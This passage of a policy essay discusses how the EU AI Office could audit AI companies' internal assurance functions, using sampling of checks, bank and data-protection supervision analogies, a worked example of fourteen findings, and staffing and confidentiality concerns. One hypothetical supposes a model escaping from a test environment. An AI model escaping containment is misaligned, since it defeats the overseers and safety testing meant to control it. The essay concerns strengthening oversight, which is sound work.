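Sometimes a good holder's work will have few recorded effects. A team that expects a careful audit may rerun a doubtful test before the auditors arrive, so the problem never becomes a finding. The regulator might learn about this only by asking engineers what they do differently because of the audits. A lack of recorded effects is therefore weaker evidence than missing working papers, but several years without a single changed decision would still need an explanation.

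Passing an early test shows little about the later ones. The first audit of X under the Digital Services Act rated the company's compliance function positively even though other parts of the business repeatedly delayed answering that function's requests.

### Repeating a sample of the holder's checks

Good working papers can still support wrong conclusions, so the regulator should repeat some of the holder's checks. Suppose the holder at the invented company examined 100 criteria last year and recorded 86 passes and 14 findings. The regulator should take most of its sample from the passes, because a holder under pressure is more likely to pass something that failed than to invent a failure.

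The regulator should choose the sample itself and do each check in two stages. It first reads the working papers to see whether they support the holder's conclusion. It then collects the evidence again from the original systems. For example, if the papers record that staff completed all twelve biological-weapons tests, the regulator gets the logs from the testing servers and counts the completed tests.

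These stages can reveal different problems. If a conclusion is correct but the papers don't support it, the holder may have been careless or taken somebody's word for it. It is more serious if the papers look complete but don't match the servers, because somebody may have given the holder false records or altered the papers later.

If eight of the 86 passes were wrong, repeating ten at random would have about a 64% chance of catching at least one. The regulator should also repeat two or three of the findings. Every wrong pass favours the company, but someone who makes honest mistakes will sometimes be too harsh, so a sample of passes alone can't show whether the holder tends to favour the company.

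The regulator needs a specialist to assess the holder's conclusions about whether a test would reveal a dangerous ability. The holder may have done a good job even if the specialist disagrees, so the regulator should check whether the holder consulted an expert and told the board how uncertain the conclusion was.

### How other regulators do it

Bank supervisors have examined internal auditors for decades. Under the last five of the Basel Committee's 2012 principles on internal audit, supervisors should talk regularly with a bank's auditors about its risks and how managers respond to weaknesses, and should assess whether the auditors have enough standing and authority. If the audit function is weak, the supervisor should report this to the board, require the bank to fix it by a deadline, and take it into account when judging how risky the bank is.

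If the assessment leads supervisors to trust a bank's auditors, they can rely on some of the auditors' work and spend more time elsewhere. The AI Office could do the same by sending fewer detailed requests to companies whose assurance holders pass the four tests. This would give managers a selfish reason to support the holder.

Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, UK financial regulators can require a firm to commission a report from an outside "skilled person", such as an accountant or a specialist consultant, or appoint the skilled person themselves. The regulator sets the questions, and the firm has to cooperate and pay for the report in both cases.

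A skilled person could spend a month inside an AI company and examine the assurance role in more depth than a small regulator could. The AI Act has no exact equivalent of a skilled person. The Commission can appoint independent experts under Article 92, but they evaluate models. A company could offer to pay for a governance review as part of a binding commitment, but it is unclear whether the Commission would accept the offer.

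The UK regulators can also interview candidates for senior posts, including head of internal audit, before approving them. They can ask how a candidate would handle a chief executive who wanted a softer report. The AI Office can't reject a company's choice of holder, but it could invite each new holder to a short meeting. The meeting would help the Office judge the holder's expertise, and the holder would know whom to call later.

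In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities carried out a much larger exercise, a coordinated review of data protection officers using a common questionnaire. Some used it to gather facts and others as part of formal investigations. They received more than 17,000 replies, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the authorities together, published the results in January 2024.

Most of the officers who replied said they had the skills they needed, had clearly defined tasks, and received no instructions on how to do their job. But the authorities also found organisations with no officer even though the law required one. Some officers lacked resources or expert knowledge. Others hadn't been given all the tasks the law requires, had conflicting duties, or didn't report to the highest level of management.

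These results are mostly self-reported by officers and their employers. An officer may not mention pressure from a manager who reads the questionnaire before it goes back. A regulator can use a survey like this to find missing officers and conflicting duties cheaply, but not to learn whether the officers' advice changed anything.

The AI Office could put the same questions to every assurance holder and compare the answers, although too few companies have models with systemic risk for a survey to produce useful statistics. If one company's holder has twelve staff and another's has a part-time assistant for a similar set of models, the second company should have to explain the difference.

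### An example: fourteen findings in a year

Suppose the invented company sends the AI Office a one-page summary of its assurance work. The holder made 14 findings last year. Managers have resolved nine, and five are overdue, including three that the holder rated high. The board met four times and never spoke with the holder in private.

The summary is fairly good evidence that the role exists and that someone is doing audits. Someone in the role who only wanted to please managers probably wouldn't have recorded 14 findings or rated at least three of them high. The company also deserves some credit for reporting the overdue repairs.

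But the repair rate of 64% (9 ÷ 14) doesn't show how serious the unrepaired findings are. Suppose four of the 14 findings were rated serious, and managers repaired only one of those but eight of the other ten. They may have started with the easy repairs, or the serious ones may have needed new software. The Office should ask for the rating, age and cause of every finding.

The three overdue findings also mean that at least one major release went ahead while a serious problem was open, because the company's rules give managers until the next major release to fix a high-rated finding. The Office needs to know who allowed this and whether the directors agreed.

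The summary also lists all 14 findings as either repaired or overdue, so none is open and still within its deadline. If the holder had made findings evenly through the year and managers usually had 90 days to fix them, about three or four would date from the last 90 days (14 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 3.5), and some of those would normally still be open. Managers may have fixed the recent ones quickly, or the holder may have stopped making findings in the autumn because the budget ran out or somebody cancelled an audit.

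The missing private meetings are a weakness in the board's oversight. If the holder's mandate requires one every quarter, the board has broken its own rule four times. That doesn't mean anyone silenced the holder, who might speak to the committee's chair by phone every week. The regulator also can't tell from the summary whether 14 is a high number, whether the nine repairs work, or whether the holder examined the company's worst risks.

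The Office's next letter could ask for:

- The full register, with the original deadline and every extension.
- The minutes of each release decision made while a high-rated finding was open.
- Evidence for three of the nine repairs, chosen by the Office.
- The audit plan, with any audits that the company cancelled or narrowed.
- The dates of all contact between the holder and the independent directors.
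- An hour with the holder, without managers or company lawyers present.

If the minutes show that the directors discussed the three findings, accepted a delay for good reasons and required temporary safeguards, the assurance role may be working reasonably well. If the directors never saw the findings, they couldn't act on them, even though the auditor was active.

### Why zero findings proves little

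If the holder reports no findings, a regulator cannot tell from that alone whether the company kept all its commitments. The holder might have examined only easy subjects, accepted managers' answers without checking them, or settled problems in conversation without recording them in the register.

In comparable work, it is unusual to find no problems in a year. Most of the online platforms audited under the Digital Services Act received a negative overall opinion in the second year. AI companies follow newer rules and change their products faster, so a holder who looks carefully should normally find at least a minor problem, such as an undated test report.

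The regulator can learn more by starting from a known problem. If a model escaped from a test environment in July, the regulator can ask what the holder had reported about that environment beforehand. If the holder hadn't examined it, they may have had good reason to examine something else first. But if the holder examined the environment in May and passed it, the regulator should repeat that check and find out what the holder missed.

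A regulator shouldn't reward a high number of findings either, for the same reason that a board shouldn't. The number is mainly a reason to look at what the holder examined. A holder with no findings should be able to show a long list of careful checks.

### Staff, secrecy and candour

The AI Office has few people to do all this checking. It employs more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Forkast (2026) reports that the office was recruiting about 40 more on contract, with applications due in September. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

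Checking assurance roles would take only a small part of that capacity. If two officials spent three weeks on each company, 15 companies would take 450 working days a year, or about two full-time jobs. Repeating the technical checks would require people with scarcer skills. The Office has sought experts' views on embedded evaluations through the European Commission's *Call for participants*, and has published a workshop report on the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Both concern model evaluation, so the Office would also need people who have run audits.

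The Office could do less of this work itself by relying on good holders of the role, as bank supervisors rely on good auditors, but it should run the four tests before it reduces its own checks.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A thief could use a register of unrepaired findings to see where a company's defences are weakest. If the Office kept the registers of every major AI company, its computers would become a very attractive target. EU law requires the Office to protect confidential information, but that won't stop a skilled attacker.

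The Office can reduce the risk by collecting less. For routine supervision, it needs only the grade, age, owner and general subject of each finding. Officials can read the details on the company's premises or on a company-controlled computer, and take away only notes without technical details. The company shouldn't be able to use secrecy to withhold whole subjects, so it should list every document it wants officials to read this way.

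Auditors may also write less candidly if they know that regulators will read everything. A holder who would have told the board that "the biological-weapons tests are close to worthless" might instead write that they "offer opportunities for enhancement". Managers might have lawyers edit drafts, and engineers might stop volunteering problems. The board would then lose the frank advice it needs, and the regulator would learn very little from the reports.

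This is a serious worry, but US bank examiners routinely read internal audit reports and working papers, and banks still produce them. US law also lets banks share legally privileged documents with their supervisors without giving other people the right to see them. Examiners' reading of internal audit reports didn't prevent the failure at Wells Fargo, but candid reports would have helped there only if somebody had tested the branches.

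The AI Office could protect candour by limiting what it reads and how it uses that information. It could read the register and a sample of reports, and read the holder's early drafts and private notes only if it suspected that somebody had hidden something. It could also announce that it won't normally seek a fine for a problem that the company itself found, reported honestly and fixed on time. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of a violation, so such a policy would fit the law.

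That policy shouldn't cover a serious finding that managers left open while they released a model. If it did, a company could record its worst problems, do nothing about them, and point to the record as proof of its honesty.
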